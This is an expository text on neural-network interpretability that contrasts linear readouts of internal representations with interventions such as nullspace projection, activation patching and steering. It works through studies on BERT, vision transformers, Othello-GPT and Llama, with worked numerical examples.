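Suppose dogs and wolves each have an alignment of 2 with the cat–lorry direction, and buses have −2. The expression gives +4 for dogs and buses, so training moves them apart, and −4 for dogs and wolves, so training makes them more alike. It gives 0 for two kinds of flower with an alignment of 0, and only the random part of the representation can distinguish them. Cohesion grows with the size of the alignment, whatever its sign. Training therefore helps most when new classes resemble the training classes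 and fall on different sides of the learned distinction. When they fall on the same side, the theory gives a simple version of the compression found in image classifiers, though far short of neural collapse.

Yoo and colleagues tested ResNets on photographs of cars, birds, products and clothing, measuring how often an image from a class absent from training had a nearest neighbour of the same class. In 29 of 32 experiments, the score was highest when the training classes came from the same domain as the new ones. Adding all of ImageNet to the training data had no clear advantage over adding only the related classes. Removing new classes that the network assigned to the same training class improved the score by 2.31 points more than removing classes at random, though the effect ranged from −6.04 to 12.71 points.

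The proof covers one gradient step and one hidden layer, so it can't show how transfer should change with depth. Even in that setting, Yoo and colleagues derive exact formulas for cohesion and separability but show the rise and fall of these quantities only by calculating examples, leaving a general proof to future work. They do report similar trends after more training steps and in deeper networks.

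Their measures also depend on distances between representations, whereas most transfer tests fit a readout. Dogs and wolves may lie close together in the learned part of the representation but still differ in the random part, where a linear readout trained on enough examples could separate them. Low separability in this theory therefore predicts that classes will cluster poorly, but it is a much weaker predictor of whether a linear readout can separate them.

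## Interventions that test whether the network uses what transfer reveals

A linear readout of layer 5 separates kitchens from churches along a direction w. Whether layer 6 responds to that direction depends on layer 6's weights, which play no part in fitting the readout. Each unit in layer 6 first computes a weighted sum u·h of the layer 5 representation h. Moving h by an amount ε along w changes that sum by ε(u·w). If u·w is zero for every unit, the change has no effect on layer 6, however accurate the readout is.

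Belinkov notes that early studies largely assumed that networks use what readouts find. Keeping the readout simple doesn't remove the risk of inferring features the network doesn't use, because the argument about w and u concerns a linear readout. Some researchers thought that only complex readouts carried this risk.

Researchers have tested in two ways whether a network uses a property that can be read from its representations. One is to train a network on data where the property is useless and check whether it can still be read. The other is to change a representation and observe the effect on the network's output.

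### Readable properties that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained a comparison network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, froze both networks, and fitted readouts to tell past from present. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

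The table shows readout accuracy in percent for a recurrent network that averages its states over all the words. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Tense | random | 63.75 | 63.07 |
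| Subject number | random | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | random | 63.89 | 63.77 |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Much of the readable information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell by about 10 to 20 points when the networks started from random vectors, though it stayed well above chance. Some of the remaining information could come from the architecture, and testing an untrained copy of the network would have checked this.

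The automatic rules for labelling tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained after filtering. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A readout could detect *c* far more accurately than chance, although *c* was irrelevant to the task. Networks with narrower representations kept less of this information, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant properties partly because they have spare capacity.

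The comparison network may have used tense on the mixed pairs, and these experiments don't rule that out. But readout accuracy was the same for a network that might have used tense and one that had no reason to, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

### Projecting a property out of BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Amnesic Probing* that if BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse. They removed properties using iterative nullspace projection.

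1. Fit a linear readout for the property.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along the directions the readout uses.
3. Fit a new readout to what is left, and repeat until readouts barely improve on always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representations to the rest of the network and measure how well it predicts words.

For a readout with a single direction w, Barez and colleagues write step 2 as

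h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In an invented example, two numbers represent each word, and the readout separates nouns from verbs with w = (1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 2. A plural noun has the representation h = (3, 1), so h·w = 4. Subtracting (4/2)w = (2, 2) from h leaves (1, −1).

| Word | Before | h·w | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
| Singular noun | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |
| Plural verb | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
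| Singular verb | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |

Nouns and verbs now coincide, while singular and plural are still distinct. But the projection can also destroy information it was not meant to remove. Suppose later layers use the first number to determine a word's position in the sentence, with 3, 1, −1 and −3 for the first to fourth positions. After the projection those values are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the first and third positions have the same value.

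One round is enough here, but BERT's representations have 768 numbers, and training new readouts keeps revealing more directions to remove. Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels, so Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. The table gives results for the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal. All columns except the second are percentages.

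| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Readout accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
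| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Readout accuracy hardly predicted the damage (rank correlation below 0.1 in absolute value, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high readout score does not mean that later parts of the network use the property.

The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. It is based on raw accuracy, which is misleadingly high for entities because always choosing the most common label already scores 86.1%. When accuracy is measured as the gain over always choosing each property's most common label, the same six properties give a rank correlation of 0.77. Six properties are too few to make either figure reliable.

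Phrase boundaries are better evidence that a layer can contain information the network no longer uses. Readouts identified them about 25 points more accurately than the baseline, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it only before the last layer.

For dependencies, random removal did almost as much harm as targeted removal, as expected when only 30 of 768 directions remain. To check whether a removal had also taken out other information, the researchers gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the dependency removal had destroyed other information. Recovery is only moderate evidence that nothing but the target property was removed, because adding labels to intact representations and retraining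 also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. If a readout relies on correlated labels, the projection also removes whatever correlates with the property.

In these tests BERT could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's training, word prediction accuracy started at about 57%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". On nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. If the removal had only damaged the representations in general, accuracy would probably have fallen more evenly across word types.

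The researchers also removed properties at earlier layers and then ran the rest of BERT. With the words visible, readouts recovered part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11, where word prediction fell by 41 points. With the words hidden, removal mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although readouts recovered part of speech well only towards the final layers. Neither result matches the pipeline order that Tenney and colleagues inferred from visible words, which places part of speech early.

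Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, readouts of the following layers lost about 6 to 13 points. When they removed it from a layer in the second half of the network, the readouts lost 17 to 46 points. A small effect in an early layer may therefore mean that BERT recomputed the information from something the projection had not removed.

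### Swapping activity between two images

Removing a property shows how the network behaves without it. Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, instead replaces one value of the property with another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied patching to a 12-layer vision transformer that counted black squares and rectangles with perfect accuracy.

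1. Run an image with two objects, A and B, and store the vector of every token at every layer.
2. Run the same image without B, which the network counts as one object.
3. At a chosen layer, replace one token's vector with the stored vector for that token.
4. Let the remaining layers run and check whether the answer changes from one to two.

A linear readout could recover the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

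The patch containing object A showed the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, swapping its vector changed the count from one to two, even though A is present in both images and readouts recovered the count poorly from such patches. In the final layers, readouts from these patches were over 90% accurate, but swapping their vectors had no effect.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information about the count from the patches to the summary token in the middle layers. If so, the patches from the one-object image can overwrite a swapped summary token's count in later layers. The unchanged answer would then show that the count at that depth can be overwritten, not that later layers do not use it. Swapping all the patches as well would prevent this, but it is the same as running the other image from that layer on. A more informative test would swap only the summary token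 and block its later input from the patches.

The architecture partly explains the results in the final layers. If the classifier uses only the summary token, as is usual in such models, nothing in a patch can affect the answer after the last block. The middle layers provide more interesting evidence.

The middle patches don't seem to carry an exact count. In one test the source image had four objects and the target had one. Swapping the vector of the shared object raised the answer to two, and adding one more patch raised it briefly to three, but swapping more never produced four. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern over 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network.

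### A readout that scores 1.000 at all 32 layers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, describe an even sharper contrast between reading a layer and intervening on it. They studied Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model of text and images, on two kinds of written problem. One gives walking directions and asks whether the walker returns to the start, and the other asks for the value of a logical expression such as "True and not False". A linear readout identified which kind of problem the model had received with an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers.

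The intervention projected one direction out of the residual stream, the difference between the model's average vectors for text tokens and for image tokens. At layer 5 this lowered accuracy on the walking problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic problems by 5.6. The drop was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4. In a separate run, removing the direction at layer 20 had no effect.

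The flat readout profile is weak evidence about spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to vocabulary, since one kind of problem contains words like "left" and "forward" and the other contains "True" and "False". The readout also tested the kind of problem, while the intervention tested a direction between text and images, so there was no strong reason for their profiles to agree.

A fairer comparison uses only each representation's position along the direction the researchers removed. This readout reached 1.000 at layer 5 and averaged 0.94 over layers 0 to 6, 0.98 over layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 over the later layers. Researchers relying on it would have picked out the first half of the network, but not layer 5 in particular.

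Twenty random directions, scaled to remove the same amount of activity, did not reproduce the causal effect, so the direction matters. But the effect needs careful interpretation. The walking problems have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right about half the time, yet accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. The model must therefore have given systematically wrong answers or failed to give usable ones, and neither is quite what one would expect if it had simply lost track of a position.

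Zhang and colleagues also removed the direction at layer 5 and added activity along it at layer 6. This recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost in that run. In the control, adding activity along random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the 8.0-point recovery is not strong confirmation that the network uses this direction.

The best direction for reading can be far from an effective direction for intervening, as in Qwen3-VL-8B, another of their models. Removing the text-image direction at layer 8 had a large effect, greater than that of removing any of 100 random directions. But a readout of that direction distinguished the two kinds of problem only 54.0% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

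### Directions that change behaviour when edited

Directions found by a readout sometimes do control the network. In an early example that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a readout to predict from a language model's hidden states whether the verb should be singular or plural. They calculated which small change to the representation would improve the readout's prediction, made that change, and let the model continue. This had little effect on ordinary text, but it improved the model's own predictions on sentences designed to test agreement, so the readout had found something the model used.

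This finding is compatible with the conclusion of Elazar and colleagues, although Belinkov contrasts the two. A model needs the subject's number to choose between "run" and "runs", so a readout for number has a good chance of finding a direction that affects that choice. Phrase boundaries are less obviously useful at the last layer.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on records of Othello games. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used readouts to locate its representation of the board, then edited that representation, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The input moves stayed the same, so the edit must have caused the change. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues edited the representation using linear directions for "mine" and "yours", the labels that had made the board much easier to read.

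Interventions on large language models have had mixed results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering, or adding a direction to a model's activity, changed whether the model refused a request or what sentiment it expressed. It also cites a 2026 study of medical triage by Basu and colleagues, in which readouts separated dangerous from safe cases almost perfectly, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on that information.

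Liu's own experiment concerned medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A readout could distinguish these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these errors on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved its accuracy. In a control experiment, the same code successfully changed how often the model refused requests.

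Liu's explanation is that the signal overlaps with activity the model needs in order to answer. About 88% of the direction for these errors was shared with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers. Steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Erasing the error signal lowered it by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures changed it by 0.3 points on average. By this test, the error signal is both readable and used by the model, but it still did not help correct the model.

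The failure may have a simpler explanation. Liu fitted the readout to the last token of the finished answer. The corresponding readout at the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason, was only 54.4% accurate, with chance at 50%. Much of the signal may therefore be a consequence of the error, in which case changing the signal would not prevent the error.

### From a readout to an intervention

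An intervention can provide evidence that the network's output depends on the part of the representation that changed, which no readout can do. But it can also mislead by putting the network in a state it never reaches on its own. In the noun and verb example, the projection moves all four words to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), where no real word was before. Later layers weren't trained on such inputs, so the output may get worse even if those layers don't use the noun-verb distinction. The tunnel reset by Masarczyk and colleagues raised the same doubt.

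A narrower swap reduces this risk. Barez and colleagues describe exchanging only the component that lies along the readout's directions. With one direction w, and representations h₁ and h₂ from two inputs, the new representation for the second input is

h₂ − (h₂·w / ‖w‖²) w + (h₁·w / ‖w‖²) w

Replacing the component of the plural verb at (−1, −3) with that of the plural noun at (3, 1) gives (1, −1) + (2, 2) = (3, 1), which is the plural noun. The result is a state the network already produces, and the word is still plural. If the network now treats the verb as a noun, swapping the component was enough to cause the change. In real networks the result will rarely match an actual representation exactly, but it should usually be closer to one than the state left by a projection.

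The opposite error is to conclude from an unchanged output that the network doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues warn that a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. BERT's recovery of part of speech and the counting network's summary token are likely examples. Intervening at several layers at once can expose such backups, but it is more likely to put the network in an unnatural state. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), assigning a role to each layer is also difficult because experiments that edit single layers suggest that the layer is too coarse a unit, and some representations may span several layers.

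Readouts are best run before interventions because they take less work. A layer profile, with the controls for untrained networks and correlated labels, identifies the properties and layers worth testing. The experimenter then removes the readout's directions at those layers and compares the damage with that from removing random directions matched in number and size. The experimenter also swaps the same component between inputs to see whether the output changes as predicted. If neither intervention has an effect, the experimenter checks for backup mechanisms before concluding that the network doesn't use the information.

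This sequence can still miss layers that matter. In Huang and Chang's network, the final-layer patches had no effect on the answer, while the middle-layer patches could change it. Choosing where to intervene by readout accuracy alone would have favoured the final-layer patches.
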